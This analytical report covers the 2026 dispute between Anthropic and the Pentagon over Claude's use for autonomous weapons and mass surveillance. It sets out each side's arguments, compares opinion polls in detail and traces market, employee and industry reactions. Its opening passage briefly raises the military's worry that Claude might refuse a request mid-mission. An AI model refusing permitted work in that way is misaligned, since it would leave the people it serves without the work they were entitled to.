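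The evidence on this point mostly favours Anthropic. No one disputes that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Amodei had also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about. The military would have had more reason to worry that the model's training would make it refuse a request in the middle of a mission, but neither of the disputed contract terms would have caused or prevented such a refusal.

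Michael also worried about the model itself. In podcast remarks quoted by Semafor, he said Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with Claude, but he didn't want it used for fighter jets because he didn't trust what a model with Anthropic's "policy preferences" might produce. Every developer trains its models towards some set of values, though, so his concern is a reason to test all of them, and it would have applied to Claude even if Anthropic had signed the contract.

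### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued first that it knew its product's limits. A language model sometimes makes mistakes that its developers cannot predict, and if it controls a weapon with no person checking, a mistake can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. The Pentagon could reply that it routinely tests weapons and can decide when one is ready, but its tests of Claude compared the model's answers with expected ones, and battlefields produce situations that nobody thought to test. Manufacturers of all kinds refuse to certify products for conditions they were not built for, and an engineer who knows of a fault has a duty to disclose it, whoever the customer is.

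Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. When people had to go through such records, no agency had enough staff to follow everyone, which protected most of the population. A capable model could combine the records into a picture of any person's life, and do this for millions of people. Each step might be legal, so a clause permitting any lawful use could permit the surveillance Anthropic feared. Amodei wrote to Michael that existing law was not written with these possibilities in mind. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

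Anthropic's argument here was weaker than its argument about weapons. Whether a legal practice should be illegal is a political judgment, and the company had no special expertise in it. It could answer that it was only declining to take part, as a person may decline work that is legal but that they think is wrong, and was not trying to make the practice illegal.

Hardly anyone disputed Anthropic's right to refuse. Amodei accepted that the department could choose its contractors, and Hegseth had boasted of having other suppliers. The court's March ruling, the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), noted that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. It declined to say who should decide which uses of AI are safe, calling that a question of public policy. The government could have got the contract terms it wanted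 by buying from another supplier. Its wider measures against Anthropic need a separate justification, because the argument that elected officials should run the military does not explain why a civilian agency, or a contractor's customer service department, had to stop using Claude.

### Leaving it to Congress

Some critics of the Pentagon didn't want Anthropic to have the final say either. On 26 February, before Trump's order, advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the congressional committees on intelligence, the armed services and oversight. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) published part of the letter, in which the groups asked why Hegseth would not commit to avoiding mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They also wrote that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as "the last line of defense" for their constitutional rights, because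 protecting those rights was Congress's job. They wanted the committees to summon Hegseth and other senior officials to testify.

Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. He thought it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law. But he said the lack of clear, up-to-date rules for advanced AI, and of real public debate about them, had created the distrust that led to a "needlessly destructive" dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), written for members of Congress, likewise treated the dispute as a matter for legislators to consider.

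If Congress decided, the Pentagon would have limits set by elected officials, as it said it wanted. Until then, each side could claim that the other was making a decision that belonged to Congress. A supplier can bargain away limits written into its contract, and an "any lawful use" term adds no limits beyond existing law, which critics consider out of date.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration set its own rule in a memorandum of 6 June, which banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. The memorandum also let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy. The ban does not cover surveillance that is already legal, such as the analysis of purchased records that Amodei had described, and a president can withdraw a memorandum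 without Congress's approval.

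## What polls on the Anthropic dispute found, February to May 2026

Most polls on the dispute found that more Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon, but the size of the lead depended on the question. Between 42% and 67% said a company could or should set limits. Among Republicans, support ranged from 14% on one question to 65% on another.

Morning Consult ran the earliest poll, for ITIF, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum and the day before Amodei publicly rejected it. The results in *Flash Survey* (2026), the firm's memo to the think tank, therefore concern a punishment that the Pentagon was still only threatening.

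Four more polls followed between 6 and 12 March, just after the supply chain risk designation. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, hired Data for Progress to run one and announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Morning Consult did the interviews for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). YouGov (2026) included a question about military AI in its regular poll for The Economist, and Change Research surveyed registered voters.

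The later polls were more varied. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-dial telephone survey, covered military AI but did not ask about Anthropic. Robbins (2026) reported a survey by TEAM LEWIS, a marketing agency. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded people's spoken answers to open questions. EMI Research Solutions (2026) reported in May on whether AI firms should do defence work at all.

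| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Do technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even against the government's wishes? | 67% yes | Democrats 73%, Republicans 65% |
| Same | Same | May AI companies restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict, 29% full access | May restrict: Democrats 58%, Republicans 43% |
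| Same | Those aware of the dispute | Is penalising Anthropic overreach or necessary? | 50% overreach, 35% necessary | Overreach: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% |
| Same | 1,976 adults | Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | 35% support, 45% oppose | Democrats 28% to 57%, Republicans 54% to 29% |
| Data for Progress for Demand Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no | Independents 62% no |
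| Same | Same | And for analysing citizens' personal data? | 66% no | Republicans 52% no, independents 76% no |
| Morning Consult for Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate, 16% ban the company, 12% require the uses, 31% not sure | — |
| YouGov for The Economist | 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | Should AI companies be able to restrict military use, or may the military use AI "any way it wants"? | 44% restrict, 25% any way, 32% not sure | Democrats 64% to 10%, Republicans 24% to 47% |
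| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Who decides if a company objects to some military uses? | 42% the company, 23% compromise, 17% the military | — |
| Same | Same | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth, 21% not sure | Democrats 78% to 4%, independents 60% to 17%, Republicans 14% to 62% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose | Democrats 20% to 72%, Republicans 56% to 27% |
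| Same | Same | Should it use AI in surveillance "for security purposes"? | 45% support, 44% oppose | Democrats 30% to 60%, Republicans 61% to 23% |
| TEAM LEWIS, in Robbins | March, 1,000 US respondents | Do you approve of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk? | 48% approve, 24% disapprove, 28% unsure | — |
| Slingshot Strategies | 23 March–3 April, 1,087 adults | After a description of the refusal: what do you think about AI in war? | Mostly opposed (spoken answers) | — |
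| EMI Research Solutions | Published in May, several survey panels | Should AI firms work with the government on defence? | 31% support, 32% oppose, 37% neither | Democrats 25% to 39%, Republicans 47% to 19% |

### From 67% to 42%

The 67% came from the question that was easiest to agree with. Morning Consult asked about private technology companies in general, so people could agree while thinking of a social network or a camera maker. It also asked about a responsibility, a duty to behave well, without mentioning anything the country might lose if companies took it seriously.

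Support fell to 53% when the same people had to weigh a company's limits against full military access "to ensure national security". The question now named the uses at stake, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which probably helped the companies, but it also mentioned national security, which probably helped the military. So about one person in seven liked the idea of corporate limits but did not support them over full military access.

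In YouGov's early March poll, 44% backed the companies, compared with 53% in ITIF's. YouGov's question did not mention surveillance, weapons or national security, and 32% of its respondents were not sure, while about 18% of ITIF's chose neither side. Among people who did choose a side, 64% backed the companies in YouGov's poll and 65% in ITIF's. The gap therefore mostly reflects more people without an opinion, and there is little sign of a national swing against companies between the two polls.

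Change Research's 42% has a different explanation, because its question offered a compromise. The share for the company was 11 points lower than in ITIF's poll, and the share for the military was 12 points lower. Together that is 23 points, exactly the share who wanted the two sides to work something out. The match must be partly luck, since the samples and wording differed, but it fits the idea that a middle option attracts people about equally from both sides. Change Research also stated each side's position more absolutely, with the company deciding "regardless of what the military wants" or the military being able to use any important American technology whether the company agreed or not. Some people rejected all three answers and asked for Congress to make rules instead.

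Together, the 23% and the 42% make 65% who would give a company at least some say, close to ITIF's 67%. In the TEAM LEWIS survey, 61% wanted private companies to have a major or limited say in decisions about military AI, and 24% wanted the government to decide alone. Public support for Anthropic having some say was therefore much broader than support for it having the final say.

Pollsters did not ask respondents who favoured a compromise whom they blamed for the breakdown in the talks. They might have sided with Anthropic, which had given up all but two of its restrictions, or with the Pentagon, which was still sending draft language on 4 March.

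The question for Americans for Responsible Innovation had a more serious gap. Respondents could choose whether the government should negotiate limits with a company that refuses, require it to allow the uses, or ban it from doing business in the United States. The options did not include letting the company refuse and buying from another one, although both sides in the lawsuits agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that. Many of the 41% who chose negotiation may have preferred that option. More people chose a complete ban (16%) than chose to require the uses (12%), even though a ban would have gone much further than the supply chain risk designation.

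### Republicans before and after the president's order

In ITIF's poll, 65% of Republicans thought technology companies had a responsibility to set limits, but only 43% would let AI companies restrict the military. The same people answered both questions on the same day, so differences between samples cannot explain this 22-point drop. When the question set a company's limits against the military's needs, support fell less among Democrats (15 points), who had less confidence in the military to begin with.

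By early March, only 24% of Republicans in the YouGov poll would let companies restrict military use of AI, and 47% thought the military should use it as it liked. In the Change Research poll a few days later, 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. Democratic support for the company rose from 58% on ITIF's second question to 64% in YouGov's poll and 78% in Change Research's. The partisan gap in support for the company was 8 points on ITIF's first question, 15 on its second, 40 in YouGov's poll and 64 in Change Research's.

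Hegseth's name accounts for at most part of the widening, since most of it had already happened by the time of YouGov's poll, whose question named no politician. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, so Republicans who followed the news knew their party's side before YouGov contacted them. The questionnaire may also have reminded them. Before the AI question, respondents answered questions about Trump's performance and the war with Iran, rated Hegseth, and said whether Trump should fire him.

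In the YouGov poll, 29% of the public had a favourable opinion of Hegseth and 43% an unfavourable one, so naming him may have gained Anthropic some Democrats and independents while losing it Republicans. Anthropic's national lead over him was 16 points, close to the 19-point lead that companies had in YouGov's question. If both results are right, the dispute became far more partisan, but the overall balance of opinion changed little.

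Comparing these polls cannot prove that Trump's order or Hegseth's name changed anyone's mind. ITIF surveyed adults, YouGov adult citizens and Change Research registered voters. The pollsters also recruited people differently and asked different questions on different dates, and none of them re-interviewed the same Republicans. A war had also begun, which usually makes people warier of restricting the armed forces.

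Random error is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall. Republicans made up 31% of YouGov's sample, or about 485 people, which gives a margin of roughly ±4.4 points. If they were a third of ITIF's sample, as in Morning Consult's March sample, the margin there was about ±3.8. The margin on the change between the two polls would then be √(4.4² + 3.8²), or about 5.8 points, less than a third of the fall. The formula is only a rough guide for online panels. No pollster in the table reported splitting a sample to isolate the effect of Hegseth's name.

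Republicans were also more willing than Democrats or independents to have AI firms do defence work, with 47% in favour and 19% opposed in EMI's poll. Yet they agreed with at least one of Anthropic's conditions. In ITIF's poll, 81% of them wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, the same share as among Democrats. They resisted giving a company the authority to insist on it. Several Trump voters who left comments for Change Research argued that Anthropic had accepted the government's money and could not then restrict the product. One man compared it to a firm that sells forks and forbids customers to use them in their right hand. His argument is weaker because Anthropic had always ruled out both uses, rather than adding the limits after signing.

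### Women, young adults and people who dislike AI

In the Change Research poll, 48% of women and 36% of men backed the company's right to decide. Men were also more supportive than women of military AI in general, by 13 points on AI target selection in Quinnipiac's poll and by 20 points on AI firms doing defence work in EMI's. Voters from military families sided with Anthropic by 44% to 35%, a narrower lead than among voters overall.

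Attitudes to AI made a large difference too. According to YouGov, people who expected AI to harm society backed companies' right to restrict the military by 52% to 18%. People who expected it to do good were split, 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, suggests that people may judge military AI as an extension of AI in general. The YouGov result fits that idea, though the study's survey took place in January, before the dispute became public.

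Anthropic's most sympathetic audience dislikes the technology it sells, which is awkward for a company that hopes to make up lost government business with new customers. YouGov found that regular users of AI were the most optimistic about its effects. Young adults are a partial exception. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) opposed AI target selection, compared with 40% of baby boomers. YouGov found that 73% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of people aged 65 and over.

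### Weapons and surveillance in different words

Support for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was high however pollsters worded the question, though not always as high as headlines suggested. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. When the next question asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. The two shares who agreed add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone could hold both views by allowing for rare exceptions, but some of these respondents were probably agreeing with whatever they were asked.

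Questions about surveillance produced a much wider range of answers. In a Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, about 24% said the government should be allowed to use AI to continuously track and analyse citizens' communications and movements. In ITIF's poll, 30% called AI-powered mass surveillance necessary for safety. Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes", and 45% supported it. On these three questions, opposition was 62%, 54% and 44%, respectively.

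The wording that got the least support was closest to Anthropic's fear that the government would combine records about ordinary Americans. Quinnipiac's question did not say whom the military would watch, so respondents could picture a foreign base or a terrorist cell. Anthropic accepted lawful foreign intelligence work, so respondents who supported that kind of surveillance did not disagree with the company. Quinnipiac also used live telephone interviewers and a random sample, which may explain some of the difference.

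Many people preferred requiring warrants for AI surveillance to banning it. In ITIF's poll, 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court warrant. 70% agreed that monitoring Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and Republicans (71%) and Democrats (74%) agreed at similar rates. Anthropic might therefore have found more Republican support by arguing for warrants than for its own right to refuse.

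Slingshot's spoken answers moved in the opposite direction when the subject became more specific. In one question, Slingshot described Anthropic's refusal, the government's response and the deal with OpenAI, then asked what people thought about AI in war. The answers were mainly opposed, especially to surveillance of Americans. In another, it cited the military's claim that AI had helped it identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first day, at a pace that would otherwise have been impossible. More people supported that than opposed it. Some of the most forceful critics mentioned the bombing of a girls' school.

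The Iran question gave people a reason to approve. Quinnipiac's question about selecting targets, asked during the same weeks, did not, and a majority opposed using AI for that purpose. Anthropic had never objected to target-finding software that leaves the final decision to a person. Approval of the strikes in Iran therefore does not imply disapproval of Anthropic's red lines, although a politician could easily present it that way.

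### Forcing a company to comply

More people objected to forced access for surveillance than for military operations. In the Data for Progress poll, 53% of likely voters said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing citizens' personal data. Because the same people answered both questions, this comparison is more reliable than any between separate polls.

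Judging by the wording that Demand Progress (2026) published, the military question was fairly balanced. It first gave the government's argument that it needed full access to stay ahead of China and Russia, then the companies' objection to weapons that kill without human approval. Respondents had to agree or disagree that the government should be able to compel access. Because people tend to agree with any statement, this format would have raised the share in favour of compulsion, so the 53% figure for opposition may be slightly low.

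ITIF's question about "emergency laws" got a closer result, with 45% opposed and 35% in favour. The question came a day after Hegseth threatened to use one such law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. Republicans supported the use of emergency laws by 54% to 29%, but 52% of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll rejected forced access for analysing citizens' data. The samples differ, but the contrast suggests that a government would face more opposition from its own supporters for forcing a company to help with domestic surveillance than for forcing it to help with weapons.

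These findings matter because officials' fear of losing public support is one thing that might protect AI companies. An administration that used emergency powers in a dispute over autonomous weapons could expect most of its own voters to approve, but in a dispute over surveillance it might lose half of them. Public trust on surveillance was already low. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, about 60% of people had little or no trust that the federal government would use AI surveillance tools without abusing them.

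### Punishing Anthropic

Two polls on the government's punishment of Anthropic appear to contradict each other. In ITIF's poll, more people said the punishment was government overreach than said it was necessary for national security. In the TEAM LEWIS survey, 48% approved of the supply chain risk label and 24% disapproved.

The wording probably explains much of this. ITIF's question described a penalty and included the criticism that it set "a dangerous precedent". TEAM LEWIS asked about a label with a technical name, and people who did not know what the label did might reasonably approve of marking a company as a risk. In ITIF's poll, 30% of respondents were unsure about supply chain risk designations even after a question about them.

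The TEAM LEWIS survey also found that 56% of respondents worried at least somewhat that the case would discourage technology companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses, which casts doubt on the idea that the public wanted Anthropic punished. Robbins reported that 38% thought restricting the Defense Department's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness, while 14% thought it would weaken it. This result is hard to interpret because respondents might have been thinking of limits imposed by the company or of the department no longer relying on it, which are opposite sides of the dispute.

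Robbins concluded that defence companies need better marketing, which his agency sells. That commercial interest doesn't invalidate the numbers, but the survey is weak evidence against the other polls because its question explained so little and it is the only one in which most opinion favoured the government's action. It does show how easily the Pentagon could win support for a measure whose name sounds like ordinary caution.

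### How much people had heard, and whom they trusted

In a Morning Consult poll taken before Trump's order, the designation and the lawsuits, 56% said they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute. More people presumably knew about these events by March, but many still had no firm view. About a third were unsure in both the YouGov poll and the one for Americans for Responsible Innovation. When Slingshot asked in late March and early April whether people had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most didn't know enough to tell them apart. A few praised Anthropic for its stand on military use and surveillance.

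People can have heard of the dispute without caring much about it. When YouGov asked people to choose their most important issue from a list of 15, 23% chose inflation, 6% national security and 5% civil liberties. AI was not on the list. These figures give a senator little reason to expect voters to reward or punish anyone over Anthropic's contract.

People also saw no obvious authority to settle the matter. When ITIF asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, an independent board led with 22%, but 25% were not sure. The board had the same appeal as the compromise option in Change Research's poll, since both took the decision away from the two parties to the dispute. But no such board had any power over the Pentagon's contracts, and ITIF did not ask who should appoint one.

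AI companies did better when they had no competition. In the TEAM LEWIS survey, 36% agreed that AI companies were trustworthy and 23% disagreed.

### Summaries that went beyond the numbers

ITIF reported in its press release that 50% of Americans considered it overreach to penalise Anthropic and 35% considered it necessary. According to Morning Consult's memo, those figures covered only people who were aware of the dispute. The memo's list of key statistics gives 47% and 29%, presumably for the whole sample. ITIF's mistake overstated opposition to the penalty by three points but narrowed its lead from 18 points to 15, so it did not clearly favour either side. More importantly, it hid that about a quarter of adults had no opinion.

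The same memo claimed that majorities were "very concerned" about every AI scenario in the poll and that this held across party lines. But among Republicans, 49% were very concerned about weapons that choose and fire on targets on their own, and 48% about mass surveillance of Americans. Both figures were just short of a majority, and these were the two scenarios in Anthropic's red lines.

Change Research's summary matched its data less closely. The firm wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies", but reported a few sentences later that Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Independents did agree with Democrats, which is a more useful finding.

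Poll sponsors that were campaigning on the issue tended to make their results sound stronger. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) announced a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. About three-quarters of the sample wanted human judgment in decisions to kill, and 76% were concerned about AI surveillance. But fewer people supported limits on the government's AI surveillance tools when asked directly, with 57% in favor and 26% opposed.

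Demand Progress said in its headline that voters strongly opposed the administration's plans to use AI for spying and war, but its questions on AI were about whether the government could force companies to provide access. A voter could object to that and still want the military to use AI from willing suppliers, as many did in other polls.

### The effect of the survey panel

EMI's respondents were almost evenly split on defence work, with 31% in favour and 32% against. But support ranged from 22% in the least favourable panel, where opponents led by 17 points, to 42% in the most favourable, where supporters led by about 20.

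Pollsters asking the same question in good faith could have reported that Americans wanted AI companies to work with the military or that they did not, depending on which of these panels they used. The 20-point range between panels is larger than the 14-point drop between ITIF's two questions and about as large as the companies' lead in YouGov's poll. YouGov recruits from its own opt-in panel, and weighting by age, sex and education does not fully correct for the attitudes that lead people to join a particular panel.

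Differences between panels matter less for comparisons within one survey. A panel with too many people who distrust the government would skew the answers to both Data for Progress questions on forced access, but the 13-point difference between the two is probably more reliable than either figure. The overall lead for companies' limits is also more reliable than any single estimate of its size, because Morning Consult, YouGov and Change Research all found a lead using different samples and wording.

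## What customers, workers, rivals and Congress did, March to December 2026

Some of the people who sided with Anthropic had switched chatbots before the March polls, because switching takes about a minute. Workers, rival companies and legislators acted more slowly and had more to lose.

### The first weekend

Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January, according to Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, an analysis for the market research firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, it ranked first.

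Part of that climb was unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic had run a Super Bowl campaign about ads coming to ChatGPT, and Claude entered the top ten for the first time on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal*. But by Lee's figures it had fallen out of the top 20 by 22 February, so the refusal is by far the best explanation for the final jump to first place.

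Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Some of the new users paid, since in-app subscription revenue rose 28% and then 25% on the same days.

ChatGPT's users were reacting to OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, which the company announced on the Friday night. US uninstalls nearly quadrupled from one day to the next, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Both increases started from a small base; Lee counted just over 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Downloads of Google's Gemini also grew faster than usual that weekend, so some people apparently left ChatGPT in protest for Google, which had agreed to loosen its own safeguards for the Pentagon.

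The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI amended the contract within days. Customer complaints probably contributed to the change, because OpenAI needed its customers' goodwill. The complaints had no effect on the Pentagon, which did not need that goodwill. ChatGPT was back at the top of the app store soon after Anthropic sued on 9 March.

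### The boycott

QuitGPT, the campaign against ChatGPT, began on Reddit and Instagram in early February, before the Pentagon deal, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. One of its first complaints was that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump. The Pentagon deal later became a better-known reason for the protest.

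The boycott's numbers are hard to interpret. The organisers claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel subscriptions, and later a total of more than 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* shows that the second figure included people who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app, or merely shared news of the boycott. OpenAI had just announced more than 50 million subscribers. If all 700,000 pledges came from subscribers who followed through, OpenAI would have lost about 1.4% of its subscribers.

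The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the loss a rounding error and pointed to an earlier decline. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before January 2026, mostly to Gemini and Grok, without any organised boycott. Any estimate of how much the refusal reduced ChatGPT's share in 2026 has to account for that trend.

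By autumn the boycott had had no visible effect on total use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's web and app sessions were flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to grow again. The flat period started seven months before anyone organised against the company.

### Whether the new users stayed

Anthropic's gains held up much better than the boycott's momentum. The estimates behind this comparison come from firms that track web traffic, app stores and card payments. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) summarises Similarweb's study of Claude's website and apps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published AppMagic's app revenue estimates in *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) compares the leading chatbots for Andreessen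 Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits to claude.ai | 203 million (January 2026) | 950 million (August 2026) | Rijo |
| Share of claude.ai visitors who had been before | 62% (August 2025) | 74% (August 2026) | Rijo |
| Claude's mobile app revenue per dollar of ChatGPT's | 3 cents (January 2026) | 31 cents (July 2026) | 凤凰网 |
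| ChatGPT's mobile audience, as a multiple of Claude's | 60 (early March 2026) | 14 (August 2026) | Lee; Moore |

Most of the growth in web visits came between January and April, when they quadrupled to 824 million. They have been nearly flat since May. The dispute, the Super Bowl campaign and the spread of Claude's coding tools all happened during that growth, and nobody has a clean way to separate their effects. An analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers, reported by Quartz, found that new paid subscriptions surged between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement of 26 February. That surge also overlapped with the advertising.

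Similarweb found that up to 45% of new claude.ai users were still visiting six months later, compared with 25% before. The data end in August, so the six-month figure covers only people who had joined by about February and leaves out most of those who joined in March.

The mobile estimates are not fully consistent. Similarweb put Claude's apps at 157 million monthly users in August. Fourteen times that would give ChatGPT about 2.2 billion, which looks far too high given that OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users in February. Either Claude's audience is smaller than Similarweb estimated or the gap is narrower than Moore's source reported. The direction is the same on every measure, though.

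The people who pay for these products may not be the people who care about the refusal. Moore reported that only 4.5% of American consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, and that the top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of all observed spending, much of it on coding and productivity tools. These heavy users choose whichever model does the work best. YouGov found that people who fear AI were Anthropic's warmest supporters, but those people are the least likely to subscribe.

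### What the designation cost

Anthropic's growth comes mainly from businesses, and the supply chain risk designation was aimed at them. Amodei reassured customers on 5 March, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the "vast majority" were unaffected because the Pentagon's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Four days later his finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the designation could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic sues the US government over its Pentagon blacklist*. The statements are compatible, because Rao was describing what would happen if customers read the designation broadly. But each suited its audience, and the court filing is best read as the upper end of the damage.

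The known losses were smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had switched to a rival model. McNamee reported in early March that some defence technology firms had told their staff to stop using Claude. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and in February Anthropic had put its annualised revenue at $14 billion.

Few large customers followed the defence firms in leaving Anthropic. Several Fortune 500 companies told Axios that they were not changing their contracts (*Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*, 2026). Bret Greenstein, an AI executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, explained that removing a tool built into a company's software is a big job. That reason doesn't depend on approval of the red lines, since a business that dislikes Anthropic's politics would find Claude just as hard to remove.

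Spending data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, suggest the same. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reported in mid-March that Anthropic was taking more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. Its share had been about 40% in early December and half by early January, weeks before the dispute became public. In April, 34.4% of Ramp's business customers paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had published *Anthropic's breakout month* on 11 February, so Anthropic's surge began before its break with the Pentagon. It may have helped that businesses could buy from both companies. Kharazian found that 16% of businesses already did, twice the share of a year earlier.

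Anthropic still listed the dispute as a risk in the prospectus for its public share offering. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers could delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over omissions. The wording is more telling than the listing, because eight months after the order Anthropic still described the losses only as possible.

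On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The shares dropped below that price within a week but were about 45% above it on 4 December. Investors had read about the dispute and bought anyway. Anthropic kept its limits and could plainly afford to. Most of the money that let it refuse came from businesses that wanted a good coding tool, and a company with the same principles but a weaker product would have had much less money to rely on.

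### Staff letters and a court brief

In the last days of February, before Hegseth's deadline, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They warned that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other, and asked their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI signed its agreement hours after the deadline.

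Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in protest on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorisation, had deserved more deliberation than they got. Altman called an all-staff meeting after the backlash. OpenAI changed the wording of its contract but did not cancel it.

On the day Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed as individuals. Senior staff rarely take a competitor's side in court, and these employees knew how such models fail. Anthropic would have seemed self-interested if it had given the judge the same information about itself.

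Google employees tried again in April, when more than 600 of them, many at Google DeepMind, asked Sundar Pichai to turn down classified military work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within days. In May, DeepMind staff in London voted to seek union recognition, with the military deal among their grievances.

The April letter had about an eighth as many signatures as the 2018 letter against Project Maven, though Google had grown from some 70,000 people to about 190,000. Roughly 0.3% of the staff signed, compared with more than 6% in 2018. Those percentages understate the signers' influence a little, since a few hundred researchers who build the models matter more to Google than the same number of people in advertising sales. But refusing the work had become more expensive for Google. Leaving Maven meant giving up a $15 million contract, while in 2026 its main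 rivals were already signing deals for classified work in a market they all expected to be enormous.

Scarce engineers could also leave the companies that said yes for Anthropic, which had refused. That would help Anthropic even if no manager at Google or OpenAI changed a decision. Employees at the rivals protected Anthropic a little, through the court brief and perhaps by joining it, but they did not stop their employers from replacing it.

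### Rivals in court and at the Pentagon

Anthropic's competitors and partners supported it against the punishment and took over its work at the same time.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each reviewed the designation and announced that they would keep selling Claude for work unrelated to defence contracts, although Hegseth's post had forbidden any commercial activity with Anthropic. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry*, described how the case had exposed business ties among AI companies that make a risk to one a risk to the rest.

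Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon had committed $33 billion, according to 凤凰网. Both companies were therefore protecting their own money as well as a principle. Apple's rivals were also protecting their own interests when they supported it in 2016, because a ruling against Apple could have been used against them, but they did not own part of Apple. Anthropic's rivals could also offer the government what Anthropic had refused, which Apple's rivals could not do for the FBI.

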